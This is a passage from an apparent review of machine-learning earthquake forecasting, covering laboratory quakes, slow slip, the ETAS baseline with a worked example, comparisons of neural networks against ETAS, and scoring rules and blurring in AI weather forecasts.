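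Published reports of warning signals are an unreliable guide to how common the signals are. *Laboratory earthquake forecasting* (Johnson, Rouet-Leduc and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2011 review by an international commission, which found that the published cases lean towards successes, so nobody knows how many earthquakes come with no signal. Researchers also rarely count how often a proposed signal appears without an earthquake. Some apparent signals don't come from the fault. Tremor-like episodes resumed near the future rupture six months before the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye in 2023, but *Low-frequency tremor-like episodes before the 2023 MW 7.8 Türkiye earthquake* links them to cement quarrying.

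### The Parkfield experiment

Seismologists forecast that an earthquake would strike Parkfield, on the San Andreas Fault in California, between 1988 and 1993. It came in 2004, and the instruments they had installed to record it picked up no obvious warning beforehand. They had based the forecast on the date of the last earthquake and the apparently regular interval between earlier ones. Similar earthquakes had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, which suggested one every 21.9 years, plus or minus 3.1.

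Unlike most of the evidence on warning signals, this was a real forecast, published years ahead. It was right about the place but wrong about the date, partly because its range was too narrow. The gaps between the earlier earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a standard deviation of 7.2 years. Dividing that by the square root of five gives 3.2, so the "plus or minus 3.1" seems to describe the uncertainty in the average gap, and single gaps vary much more. Even so, the 38-year gap before the 2004 earthquake was longer than any earlier one.

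Faults can also break early. The great Kamchatka earthquake of 2025 came 73 years after the one in 1952, about half the usual interval. *Pacific tsunami records suggest similar rupture locations of two great Kamchatka earthquakes* (2026) favours the explanation that energy builds up fastest just after an earthquake and more slowly later. If so, a fault halfway through its usual interval may already have enough energy for another great earthquake.

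### Sounds from a laboratory fault

Laboratory faults slip every few seconds, so researchers have many events to learn from. In *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes*, Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and colleagues (2017) used an apparatus that squeezes two thin layers of granular material between three blocks and drives the middle block at a constant speed. The block repeatedly sticks and then jumps while a sensor records faint sounds from the layers.

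The researchers cut the recording into short windows and calculated about 100 statistics for each, such as the mean and the variance. They trained a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees, to estimate the time to the next slip from a single window. On slips it had not seen, the model accounted for 89% of the variation in the true waiting times (an R² of 0.89). A baseline that used only the regular timing of the slips had an R² of 0.3. The model's typical error was therefore about 40% of the baseline's, which is a skill of 0.6.

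Early in each cycle, the most useful statistic was the variance of a faint sound that researchers had taken for noise. The variance grew steadily as stress built up, probably because the grains were creaking and grinding past one another. The model also worked at loads it had not trained on, so it must have learned more than the usual interval between quakes. *Predicting laboratory earthquakes with machine learning* (2020) reports a similar result with a layer of salt, at several driving speeds that made the intervals vary.

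The models made all these predictions after the experiments had finished, but they were scored on slips they had not seen. Results were worse on harder data from the same apparatus, in which slips came less regularly. Johnson and others used these data for a public contest in 2019, which 4,521 teams entered. During the contest, teams could see their scores on 13% of the test data, where the best average error fell to 1.08 seconds. On the other 87%, which stayed hidden until the end, the winning team's error was about 2.3 seconds. Johnson and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting and to slow changes in the fault during the experiment. One leading team improved its results by predicting how far the fault was through its cycle instead of how many seconds were left before the next slip.

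The contest used one small fault in one experiment. A real fault has many patches that catch and slip, in rock of varying strength. The laboratory block moves at about 5 thousandths of a millimetre a second, about 3,000 times as fast as a fault that moves 5 cm a year. In Scientific American's *Can Artificial Intelligence Predict Earthquakes?*, the seismologist Chris Scholz called the research exciting but saw many problems in applying it to real earthquakes.

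### Slow slip in Cascadia and New Zealand

Cascadia's slow slip is the closest natural match to the laboratory cycle. Hulbert and colleagues used recordings from seismic stations on Vancouver Island between 2005 and 2018. For each day, they averaged the energy of faint vibrations over the previous three months. They trained a model on the first half of the record to estimate the time to the next slow slip, then tested it on the second half.

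For most events in the test, the estimate was close to zero for several weeks before the slip began. The model missed the 2018 event, and its estimates early in each cycle were poor. Quanta Magazine reports that a first version of the work anticipated four of the five slow slips between 2013 and 2018. The model used only past data for each estimate, as a real forecast would, but the researchers already had the whole record. They showed that the time of year couldn't explain the result. A countdown from the last slow slip would be a harder baseline to beat, since most slow slips come 13 or 14 months apart.

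When Hulbert and colleagues averaged all the cycles, the energy began to rise about 100 days before the slip. They found this pattern afterwards, using both the training and test events. The only station outside the slow-slip area showed no rise, which is good evidence that the signal comes from the fault.

Keane and colleagues attempted a more ambitious forecast in New Zealand, where slow slip is less regular and ordinary earthquakes interrupt it. They fitted a physical model of heat and water pressure in the fault to GPS records and used the model's smooth curve in place of the noisy data. To forecast, they found similar past states and followed what came next. Starting from each of the 100 days before a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in 2024, they calculated a date for the earthquake. On average, the date was 6.1 days too early, give or take 3.4 days.

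They describe this as predicting the earthquake a week in advance, but six days is the forecast's error, not how much warning it gave. They also made the forecast in hindsight, for one earthquake, and took the timing from one of the three stations where their model fitted best.

Their 38-day estimate of the forecast limit has a similar weakness. They calculated it from how fast errors grow in the smoothed record, and it is about twice the limit for the unsmoothed data. Smoothing can slow the growth of errors without making the fault more predictable, much as coarse training data does in AI weather models. Forecasts that began 100 days ahead, far beyond the limit, still came within days of the right date, so some of their accuracy probably comes from the regular cycles in the physical model.

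### Strain near Parkfield

In *Slow slip modulates low-frequency seismicity on the Parkfield segment*, Zali, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues (2026) studied records from 2009 to 2016 from borehole strainmeters, which measure tiny changes in the shape of the surrounding rock. A neural network compressed each day's record into 24 numbers, and a clustering program grouped similar days. The method found 90% of the 71 slow slips that people had identified by eye, plus 21 new ones. Each lasted 25 to 100 minutes.

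They then counted low-frequency earthquakes, faint tremors deep on the fault, within 10 km of the main instrument. The daily count was higher on the day of a slow slip and on the two days after it than on randomly chosen days. Slow slips had at most a weak link with ordinary earthquakes. They also seem to be less than 4 km down, while the low-frequency earthquakes are at least 16 km down, so it is unclear how one would affect the other.

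Zali and colleagues found this pattern in past records and did not try to forecast anything. The pattern can't show whether slow slip warns of a large earthquake, because the last one at Parkfield was in 2004, before the records they used began.

### Clusters before five large earthquakes

In *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization*, Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues (2026) studied the run-up to large earthquakes. They grouped small earthquakes that were close together in time and space into families, and described each family with about 100 numbers, such as how tightly packed it was and how much strain it released. A clustering program sorted the families into categories without being given the time of the large earthquake. The researchers then checked whether an unusual category had appeared before it.

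In another test, they fitted the categories to the early years of each record, then added later families one at a time and watched for families that no longer fitted.

| Earthquake | Unusual families before it | Change in the step-by-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Kahramanmaraş, Türkiye, 2023, magnitude 7.8 | For about 8 months | From mid-2022 |
| L'Aquila, Italy, 2009, magnitude 6.1 | For about 3 months | About 1 month before |
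| Iquique, Chile, 2014, magnitude 8.1 | For about 2 weeks | About 2 weeks before |
| Amatrice, Italy, 2016, magnitude 6.2 | None | None |
| Noto, Japan, 2024, magnitude 7.5 | None | None |

Earlier studies had already reported a build-up before each of the three earthquakes, which makes the successes less surprising. The step-by-step test is closer to a forecast, but the researchers knew the outcomes when they designed it. It also gives no date or magnitude, and an expert has to judge whether a new category is dangerous.

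Similar families appeared at other times. The most worrying category included a small family in Türkiye in 2018 and small families at L'Aquila in 2006 and 2007, years before the large earthquakes. At Noto, the most worrying families were aftershocks of a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 2023, and only the calmer category remained by the time of the magnitude 7.5 earthquake.

All five records end in a large earthquake, so they can't show how often such families appear when no large earthquake follows. Without that rate, which was 3% in the example at the start of this section, nobody can say how much a new family should raise the odds of a large earthquake. Researchers could estimate it by fixing every setting of the method and running it on catalogues from many regions, most of which had no large earthquake.

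### The official position

Phelan (2026), in *Scientists Used AI to Find Hidden Earthquake Signals*, quotes the US Geological Survey's public guidance: "Neither the USGS nor any other scientists have ever predicted a major earthquake". The agency doesn't expect to know how to predict one in the foreseeable future.

The 1975 Haicheng earthquake in China is the best-known apparent exception, because officials evacuated people before it struck. A year later, as Mousavi and colleagues recount, an unpredicted earthquake devastated Tangshan, in another part of China. Recent earthquakes are the one dependable signal seismologists have, and ETAS uses them to make forecasts.

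## Setting the simple baseline for earthquake forecasts

A machine-learning earthquake forecast should at least beat ETAS, the formula the statistician Yosihiko Ogata published in 1988, when both use the same earthquake catalogue. ETAS has fewer than ten adjustable numbers, and using it to forecast the day after a large earthquake takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### The laws behind ETAS

In 1944 Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter published a formula for how much small earthquakes outnumber large ones:

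number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more = 10^(a − b × m)

Here a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1, so each one-unit increase in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. A region with 73 earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more should have about seven a year of magnitude 4 or more, one of magnitude 6 or more every 14 years, and one of magnitude 7 or more every 137 years.

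Aftershocks die away in a regular way too. The Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori found the pattern in 1894, and Tokuji Utsu extended his formula in 1961:

aftershocks per day, t days after the main shock = K ÷ (t + c)^p

In the Omori-Utsu formula, the rate of aftershocks at time t after the main shock is K/(t + c)^p. K sets how many aftershocks there are, and p, usually near 1, sets how fast they die away. If p is 1, the rate after ten days is about a tenth of the rate after one day. The short delay c keeps the rate finite at the moment of the main shock. In 1970 Utsu added that the number of aftershocks grows exponentially with the magnitude of the main shock.

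ETAS combines these laws by treating every earthquake as a possible main shock. Any earthquake can trigger aftershocks, which can trigger their own, and a constant background accounts for the earthquakes that no earlier one triggered. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, write the rate at time t as:

rate(t) = μ + sum over past earthquakes i of κ(mᵢ) × g(t − tᵢ)

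κ(m) = A × e^(α × (m − m₀))

g(s) = ((p − 1) ÷ c) × (1 + s ÷ c)^(−p)

The first function, κ, is the average number of aftershocks that an earthquake of magnitude m triggers directly. The second, g, spreads them over time according to Omori's law. The model draws each new earthquake's magnitude at random from the Gutenberg–Richter law, independently of earlier earthquakes.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
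|---|---|---|
| μ | Background earthquakes per day | 0.2 |
| tᵢ, mᵢ | Time and magnitude of past earthquake i | One earthquake of magnitude 7 |
| m₀ | Smallest magnitude counted | 3 |
| A | Direct aftershocks of an earthquake of magnitude m₀ | 0.08 |
| α | How fast that number grows with magnitude | 2.04 |
| c | Delay before the decay sets in | 0.011 days (16 minutes) |
| p | Speed of the decay | 1.08 |
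| b | Slope of the Gutenberg–Richter law | 1 |

The background rate is a made-up value for a fairly active region. The values of m₀, A, α, c and p come from simulations by Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*. The formula printed there omits the factor (p − 1) ÷ c and has a slightly different decay term. With that formula, the same values would make each earthquake trigger more than ten others on average, and the sequence would never end. With Zhuang and Sornette's formula, the average is 0.70. ETAS values can be copied from one paper to another only if the formulas match.

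### A forecast by hand

Suppose an earthquake of magnitude 7 has just struck the region in the example. Its direct aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more should number:

κ(7) = 0.08 × e^(2.04 × 4) = 0.08 × 3,498 ≈ 280

The share that falls in the first day follows from adding up g over that day:

1 − (1 + 1 ÷ 0.011)^(−0.08) = 1 − 91.9^(−0.08) ≈ 0.30

That gives about 85 direct aftershocks on the first day. Aftershocks of aftershocks bring the total to roughly 100, and background earthquakes add almost none. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, the expected number falls by a factor of ten for each unit increase in magnitude. The chance of at least one earthquake is approximately 1 − e^(−expected number), which is slightly too high because earthquakes cluster.

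| Magnitude | Expected number, first day | Chance of at least one | Chance on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 10 | Almost certain | 2% |
| 5 or more | 1 | 63% | 0.2% |
| 6 or more | 0.1 | 10% | 0.02% |
| 7 or more | 0.01 | 1% | 0.002% |

The chance of another magnitude 7 earthquake has risen 500-fold but is still only 1%. The danger also falls quickly, with only about ten of the direct aftershocks expected on the second day.

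The calculation ignores location. In the fuller version of ETAS that Stockman and colleagues use in EarthquakeNPP, each earthquake raises the rate most at its own location and less with distance, over an area that grows with magnitude. This version also cuts off the decay at long times. Without that cutoff, the simple formula with p as low as 1.08 predicts that about 30% of the 280 aftershocks will come more than a century later.

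ETAS has known limitations. In the model, an earthquake can only raise the rate of later ones, although a large earthquake also relieves stress. The model usually spreads aftershocks in a circle, but real ones tend to line up along the fault, and its background rate never changes. Even so, government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland use it for their forecasts.

### Thirteen thousand parameters against two

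The best-known dispute about an earthquake baseline was over predicting where aftershocks happen. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries, Brendan Meade and two colleagues, from Harvard and Google, published a neural network in *Nature* that predicted aftershock locations far better than the standard physical method. A year later, a formula with two adjustable numbers predicted them just as well as the network.

DeVries and colleagues took 199 main shocks from around the world, divided the area around each into cells, and calculated how the main shock had changed the stress in each cell. Their neural network received the absolute values of the six independent components of the stress change, and the negatives of those values. It estimated the probability that the cell would have at least one aftershock. The network had six hidden layers of 50 units each and 13,451 parameters in total.

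The network had an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.85. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen cell that had an aftershock than to a randomly chosen cell that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Coulomb stress, the usual measure of whether a stress change pushes a fault towards slipping, scored 0.58. *Nature*'s news service reported the result under the headline "Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks".

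In *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) replied with a logistic regression, a single-unit network that adds up its weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. They had already found that much smaller networks performed as well as the original.

| Model | Inputs | Adjustable numbers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVries and colleagues' network | 12 stress values | 13,451 | 0.85 |
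| Network with one hidden layer | 12 stress values | 421 | 0.85 |
| Single neuron | Sum of the sizes of the stress changes | 2 | 0.85 |
| Single neuron | Distance from the rupture and average slip | 3 | 0.86 |
| Coulomb stress | Calculated stress change | None | 0.58 |

The last of the single-neuron models amounts to a short formula, in which r is the distance from the part of the fault that broke, d is how far the fault slipped, and C, β₁ and β₂ are the three fitted numbers:

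odds of an aftershock = C × d^β₂ ÷ r^β₁

The large network could hardly learn more than that aftershocks are more likely close to the rupture and after a bigger slip, which seismologists already knew. Its inputs were stress changes without their signs, so they didn't distinguish the sides of the fault that the earthquake loaded from those it relieved. They mostly reflected the distance to the rupture and its size.

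DeVries and colleagues had themselves reported that several simple stress measures, including the sum in the table, scored about as well as their network. The network helped them find measures that outperformed Coulomb stress, but it didn't outperform those measures, which were the baseline to beat. Meade published a reply alongside the comment in *Nature*.

The 0.58 for Coulomb stress may also be a weak baseline. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, suggests that the score depends on how much of the region's existing stress the main shock is assumed to have released. If the calculation assumed that all of it was released, the Coulomb pattern would surround the rupture much as real aftershocks do, and might score about 0.85. Mignan calls this speculation, and nobody had tested it when he wrote.

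Another critic, the data scientist Rajiv Shah, told the authors and *Nature* that information from the test data might have leaked into the training data. The network scored higher on the test data than on its own training data, which is unusual. Shah also got similar results from 1,500 rows of data instead of the original 4.7 million. *Nature* reviewed the complaint and decided not to act. The single neuron's result suggests that leakage wasn't needed to reach 0.85, because its two adjustable numbers can't memorise individual cells. A pattern that simple can also be learned from 1,500 rows.

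### Scores that need no warning signal

Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 articles from 1994 to 2019 that used neural networks to predict earthquakes. Nearly all reported success, but only 47% compared the network with any baseline, as the aftershock paper did. Most of those used another machine-learning method, and the rest used random data or a constant earthquake rate, which is easy to beat because earthquakes cluster.

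One study used earthquakes simulated with ETAS to test how high a forecast could score without detecting any special warning before a large earthquake. The simulations contain no such warning because each earthquake's magnitude is random. The forecast method counted recent earthquakes and extrapolated with the Gutenberg–Richter law to predict whether a main shock above a given magnitude would occur in the next 100 days. Its R-score was the share of main shocks it caught minus the share of quiet periods in which it raised a false alarm. The best R-score was as high as 0.67 because some simulated regions were much more active than others, and the recent counts showed which ones.

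One published network for Taiwan, which treated maps of recent earthquakes as images, had an R-score of 0.303. Randomly shuffled catalogues gave scores of 0.065 at most, but shuffling removes the clustering that any simple method can use. The Gutenberg–Richter score shows that a forecast can reach a score of that size without any knowledge of warning signals. It came from different data, though, so it doesn't show that the Taiwanese network learned nothing.

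Small tests make such scores even less reliable. A widely cited 2007 study got a perfect R-score of 1 for earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, but its test included only two of them. When Mignan and Broccardo repeated their own test on sets of ten simulations, the best score in each set ranged from −0.3 to 1.0.

### Replacing the formula with a network

Newer networks called neural point processes can be compared directly with ETAS, because both forecast a rate of earthquakes that changes over time and researchers can score both with the same log-likelihood. A neural point process replaces the fixed functions κ and g with a network. A typical design reads the waiting times and magnitudes of the latest 20 earthquakes one by one, compresses them into 64 numbers, and uses those to calculate the rate until the next earthquake. The design doesn't require the rate to follow Omori's law or to jump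 after a large shock, so the network has to learn both from the catalogue.

This flexibility could help where the ETAS formula is wrong. The networks are also faster, because fitting ETAS means comparing each earthquake with every earlier one. That is about 5 billion pairs for a catalogue of 100,000 earthquakes, while a network that uses only the previous 20 earthquakes needs 2 million. The British Geological Survey's *New research shows artificial intelligence earthquake tools forecast aftershock risk in seconds* presents speed and low computing requirements as major benefits for forecasters who must keep up with a crisis.

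In 2023 Kelian Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues reported that their network, RECAST, forecast earthquakes in Southern California better than ETAS when they trained it on more than about 10,000 earthquakes. They compared it with a version of ETAS that used earthquakes' times and magnitudes but not their locations.

The other early gain came from Italy, where a series of earthquakes in 2016 and 2017 devastated Amatrice and Norcia. A neural network that detects earthquakes in seismic recordings had enlarged the catalogue of this sequence from 82,000 earthquakes to about 900,000. In *Forecasting the 2016-2017 Central Apennines Earthquake Sequence with a Neural Point Process*, Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2023) used both ETAS and another neural network to forecast the timing of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, gradually adding smaller earthquakes to both models' input data.

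With only the larger earthquakes, the two models did about equally well once the network had enough training data. As the team added smaller earthquakes, down to magnitude 1.2, ETAS got worse and the network held steady or improved. Much of this difference probably comes from small aftershocks missing from the catalogue, because the shaking after a large shock hides them from the instruments. By the rule the team used in its simulations, the catalogue lacks all earthquakes below about magnitude 3.0 an hour after a magnitude 6.5 earthquake, and all those below 2.0 after a day. ETAS treats the missing aftershocks as if they never happened. The network can learn that a catalogue is incomplete right after a large shock, and its biggest gains came in the first two hours after the Norcia earthquake.

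The team checked this with simulated earthquakes. When they fitted both models to a complete catalogue generated with ETAS, the models' scores did not differ significantly. After they deleted the small earthquakes that instruments would have missed, the network scored better at most of the thresholds.

This is good evidence that networks handle incomplete records better than ETAS, but weaker evidence that they forecast better overall. A forecaster can avoid most of this problem by giving ETAS only the larger earthquakes, and across all the thresholds neither model was significantly better. The network was also generally worse than the Gutenberg–Richter law at forecasting magnitudes.

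### Five networks against ETAS

EarthquakeNPP is a more demanding test. Stockman and colleagues collected five Californian catalogues, split each by date so that models trained on earlier earthquakes and forecast later ones, and tested five published networks. Earlier papers had reported good results on earthquakes for all five, but had not compared any of them with the full version of ETAS, which models locations as well as times.

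Their main evidence had been a benchmark built in 2021 from Japanese earthquakes between 1990 and 2020. The benchmark alternated training and test periods, so a network could train on the aftershocks of an earthquake that it then had to forecast. It also left out November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier. That period includes the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, the largest recorded in Japan, whose aftershocks were the kind that forecasters most need to get right.

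No network outperformed ETAS overall on the new benchmark. ETAS forecast the locations of earthquakes best in every catalogue. Its lead in forecasting their timing was small, and in a few cases a network was marginally ahead.

Two of the networks can simulate whole sequences of earthquakes, so Stockman and colleagues also tested them the way seismologists test official forecasts. Each model simulated the next day 10,000 times and passed if the real number and locations of earthquakes fell within the range of its simulations. A perfect model should pass on about 95% of days.

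| Catalogue | Test | ETAS | SMASH (network) | DSTPP (network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of California | Number of earthquakes | 95.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| All of California | Locations | 92.0% | 68.6% | 88.6% |
| Southern California | Number of earthquakes | 92.6% | 69.6% | 27.4% |
| Southern California | Locations | 88.3% | 51.1% | 6.1% |
| San Jacinto fault zone | Number of earthquakes | 88.3% | 69.3% | 0.5% |
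| San Jacinto fault zone | Locations | 86.6% | 84.5% | 30.9% |

A model can do well on many quiet days but fail on the busiest days, which matter most. All three models forecast too few earthquakes on the busiest days, including those after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010.

The networks did worst against ETAS during large sequences because none of the five used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, so they treated a magnitude 7 the same as a magnitude 3. Several also used only a short history of earthquakes. In the worked example, about 20 aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more would follow in the first 25 minutes. A network that uses only the latest 20 earthquakes would then no longer have the main shock in its input, and could infer it only from how close together the recent earthquakes were. ETAS includes every past earthquake in its sum.

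The benchmark is therefore strong evidence against these five networks but weaker evidence against neural networks in general. The five did best in quiet periods, when ETAS assumes a constant background rate of earthquakes but the real rate drifts. They also improved relative to ETAS at forecasting timing when the Southern Californian catalogue included smaller earthquakes, as the network in Italy did.

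### Putting the laws into the network

In 2026 several researchers built Omori's law into their networks instead of leaving the networks to learn it from data. Fusion, a model by Xiong and colleagues, has the same 20-earthquake memory as the earlier networks, but also receives ETAS's expected number of earthquakes between the last earthquake and the moment in question. The network can therefore use the ETAS forecast where it works and adjust it elsewhere.

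Fusion forecast the timing of the Italian sequence better than both ETAS and a purely neural model when all three could use small earthquakes. On the five EarthquakeNPP catalogues, a version with fixed ETAS values had the best timing scores at the lowest magnitude threshold. But Fusion does not model locations, and ETAS had its clearest lead over the networks in forecasting them. Fusion's magnitude forecasts were not consistently better than those from the Gutenberg–Richter law.

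*PISAS v1.0* (D'Alessandro, 2026) describes a neural network that forecasts aftershocks right after a large earthquake, before any have been recorded. It uses the earthquake's magnitude, its depth and recent activity nearby to predict how many aftershocks of magnitude 4.5 or more will follow within 30 days. The network's output goes through Omori's law, so it can't predict negative aftershock rates or rates that increase with time. It was at least as accurate as a similar network without these limits.

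D'Alessandro's baseline was a straight line that used only the magnitude. On earthquakes from 2020 to 2025, the network's typical error was 5.0% smaller than the line's. This is a small gain given how much room there is for improvement, since earthquakes of similar magnitude can differ by a factor of ten or more in their number of aftershocks. The network could barely predict how fast the aftershocks would die away. D'Alessandro had only 175 aftershock sequences to work with.

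Zhu (2026) dropped both the laws and the event-by-event approach in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*. The model, QuakeGen, uses the same kind of technique as AI image generators. It uses maps of recent earthquakes to generate maps that forecast how many will follow in each cell and the magnitude of the largest. Running it many times gives an ensemble.

QuakeGen matched ETAS on daily forecasts for two of the EarthquakeNPP regions in Southern California, which the earlier networks had not consistently done. On aftershock sequences around the world, it beat the model behind the US Geological Survey's official aftershock forecasts. That model, by Paul Reasenberg and Lucile Jones, is easier to beat than ETAS because it describes the aftershocks of a single main shock with typical values for the region, so it misses the bursts that follow a large aftershock.

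Gains over ETAS also depend on how carefully researchers fit ETAS. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) first compared its network with an ETAS baseline fitted to a different version of the catalogue. After the corrections, the network's remaining gain of 3.41% for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 came from a single case.

### The Bristol test of next-day forecasts

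Most of these results come from past earthquakes, but in October 2026 a team led by the University of Bristol reported a test of forecasts made before the earthquakes happened. The team evaluated more than 50,000 next-day forecasts for California, which 27 models had issued over more than a decade. Environmental News Network's *New Forecasting Research Could Help Millions Living in Earthquake-prone Regions* calls the test the strongest evidence yet that models can reliably describe the next day's pattern of earthquakes.

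In this study, Bayona and colleagues found that every model forecast too few earthquakes on the days when the largest sequences began. "Reliably" therefore refers to the usual pattern of clustering, not to warning of large shocks. The forecasts also predate the five neural networks in EarthquakeNPP, so the study supports ETAS-type forecasts but can't show whether neural networks are better. The 50,000 forecasts average about 1,900 per model, or roughly five years' worth, so many of the models can't have run for the whole period. A fair ranking would compare them only on the days they share.

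Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026), in *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, tested a version of ETAS that includes California's mapped faults. They ran it after the fact, giving it only the information forecasters would have had each day. Over ten years, the number of earthquakes it forecast was generally consistent with the number that occurred.

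An earlier Californian test shows why forecasts issued in advance matter. Researchers had multiplied several long-term earthquake maps together, and the combined maps had looked better than a simple map in hindsight. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* tested the combined maps on 40 new earthquakes from 2011 to 2020. None of these maps was significantly more informative than the benchmark, a single map that smooths out the locations of past earthquakes. With only 40 earthquakes, the test would have detected a large gain but could have missed a small one.

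### Why a short formula is hard to beat

The main reason is that large earthquakes are very rare but produce a big share of all aftershocks. In the worked example, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, but each one triggers 7.7 times as many aftershocks. Earthquakes between magnitude 7 and 8 are therefore 10,000 times rarer than those between 3 and 4, but still trigger about a third as many aftershocks in total.

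A network has to learn what large earthquakes do from the few in its training data. EarthquakeNPP's catalogue for all of California has 79,037 training earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, only about eight of those should reach magnitude 6.5. ETAS doesn't need many large earthquakes, because it assumes that the number of aftershocks grows with magnitude at a steady rate. It can estimate that rate mostly from thousands of smaller earthquakes and extend it to the large ones.

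Those few examples also vary widely. Zhuang and Sornette show that the number of aftershocks per earthquake has infinite variance when α is more than half of b × ln 10, which is about 1.15 if b is 1. In the example α is 2.04, well above this threshold. One large earthquake can then outweigh thousands of others in the training data. A flexible network may learn the peculiarities of that single sequence, which a formula with nine adjustable numbers is much less able to do.

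Another reason is that the laws may already capture most of the predictive information in a catalogue. Zhuang and Sornette measure predictability as the information gain of the true process over a constant rate, which no model can exceed on average. If earthquakes really followed ETAS, the best possible network could only match it, as the network in the Italian study did on simulated earthquakes. Real earthquakes don't follow ETAS exactly, but networks have succeeded mostly where ETAS is known to be wrong, such as when the background rate drifts, the catalogue misses small aftershocks, or aftershocks line up along a fault. Correcting these errors changes forecasts much less than Omori's law does. In the worked example, the laws alone raised the chance of a large earthquake 500-fold.

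The results on magnitude are the most discouraging for warning of large earthquakes. The neural models can improve forecasts of when earthquakes happen, but neither Fusion nor the network in Italy consistently forecast magnitude better than a law that ignores past earthquakes. If the size of the next earthquake is independent of past earthquakes, as ETAS assumes, better models of the same catalogue will improve the forecast of a magnitude 7 only as much as they improve the forecast of a magnitude 3.

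### Data that could change this

Bigger catalogues alone have helped less than people hoped. When researchers gave ETAS the enlarged Italian catalogue, its forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more didn't improve. Networks can make better use of the small earthquakes, as in the Italian study and Fusion, but so far only to forecast timing.

Different kinds of data have more potential. In Zhuang and Sornette's framework, a new measurement helps to the extent that it carries information about future earthquakes that isn't already in the catalogue. Strain, slow slip and the other possible warning signals might add such information for large earthquakes, but nobody has yet shown that any of them does.

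Machine-learning models have the best prospects of improving on ETAS in the first hours after a large shock. ETAS then has only data from the main shock and a few aftershocks, so it forecasts further aftershocks in a nearly circular patch around the epicentre. A long rupture produces aftershocks along its whole length, so much of that patch is in the wrong place until enough aftershocks have occurred to trace the fault. Zhu suggests giving QuakeGen maps of known faults, the direction in which the main shock slipped, and satellite or GPS measurements of how the ground moved. A detailed model of the rupture would help most, but seismologists rarely have one that early.

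Training networks on earthquakes from the whole world should also ease the shortage of large examples, though it mixes regions whose faults behave differently. QuakeGen's global version does this by scaling each map to the length of the rupture, so that magnitude 5 and magnitude 8 earthquakes take up similar shares of their maps.

A fair test of a network that uses new data would give the same data to ETAS. Some researchers have already extended ETAS to use information about the main shock's source. If a network with a fault map beats an ETAS without one, the improvement may come entirely from the map, as most of DeVries and colleagues' improvement came from the distance to the rupture. Running both models with and without the new data would show how much of the improvement comes from the data and how much from the network.

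## Choosing the score and checking the test

Even with a fair baseline, a less useful forecast can get the better score. Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall in one of two neighbouring map cells, each equally likely. One forecaster predicts 10 mm in one cell and none in the other. Half the time she is exactly right, and half the time she is 10 mm out in both cells, a squared error of 100, so her mean squared error is 50. A second forecaster predicts 5 mm in each cell. He is always 5 mm out in both, so his mean squared error is 25. His score is better, but his forecast is never right, and someone who relied on it and cleared the drains only when it reached 8 mm would never clear them.

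The best forecast depends on the score. If a cell has a 30% chance of 10 mm of rain and otherwise stays dry, forecasting the mean, 3 mm, minimizes expected squared error. Forecasting the median, 0 mm, minimizes expected absolute error, so a forecaster judged on absolute error does best to predict no rain.

Scores for probabilities can avoid this problem. The forecaster who gave the observed 70% chance of rain had the best Brier score, and Zhuang and Sornette show that the expected log-likelihood is also best only when the forecast is the true probability. Statisticians call such a score proper, because forecasters do best by giving the probabilities they actually believe.

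### Why networks blur

A network trained on squared error learns to forecast the average of all the outcomes that could follow from its input, like the forecaster with 5 mm in both cells. Six hours ahead, those outcomes are nearly identical, so the average looks like real weather. Ten days ahead, a storm could be in any of several places, so the average is a broad, weak depression unlike any of the possible storms.

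Averaging over the possible positions of a weather pattern removes small features first. The table shows how much of the pattern remains when its position is uncertain by 250 km (one standard deviation of a bell curve). Energy falls faster than strength because it is proportional to the square of strength.

| Distance from one crest to the next | Strength left | Energy left |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 km | 93% | 86% |
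| 2,000 km | 73% | 54% |
| 1,000 km | 29% | 8% |
| 500 km | 0.7% | 0.005% |

Researchers look for blurring by comparing a forecast's energy with the real atmosphere's at each spatial scale. Real winds have about as much small-scale energy on day ten as on day one. In a network trained on squared error, small-scale energy drops below the real amount, and the gap usually widens as the forecast goes on. Training on many forecast steps in a row makes the blurring worse, as the German weather service found when it built AICON, because the network then has to allow for more uncertainty.

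Blurring also improves long-range scores without adding information. If a forecast's departures from climatology are as strong as the real ones and have a correlation of 0.4 with them, its mean squared error is 2 × (1 − 0.4), or 1.2 times climatology's. Multiplying every departure by 0.4 reduces the error to 1 − 0.4², or 0.84 times climatology's. The forecast now beats climatology, and its root-mean-square error is 16% smaller than before. A blurred AI model can therefore score better at day ten than a sharp physics-based forecast that contains just as much information. It is fairer to compare the AI model with the average of a physics-based ensemble, which has smoothed out the same uncertain detail.

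### Scoring the whole distribution

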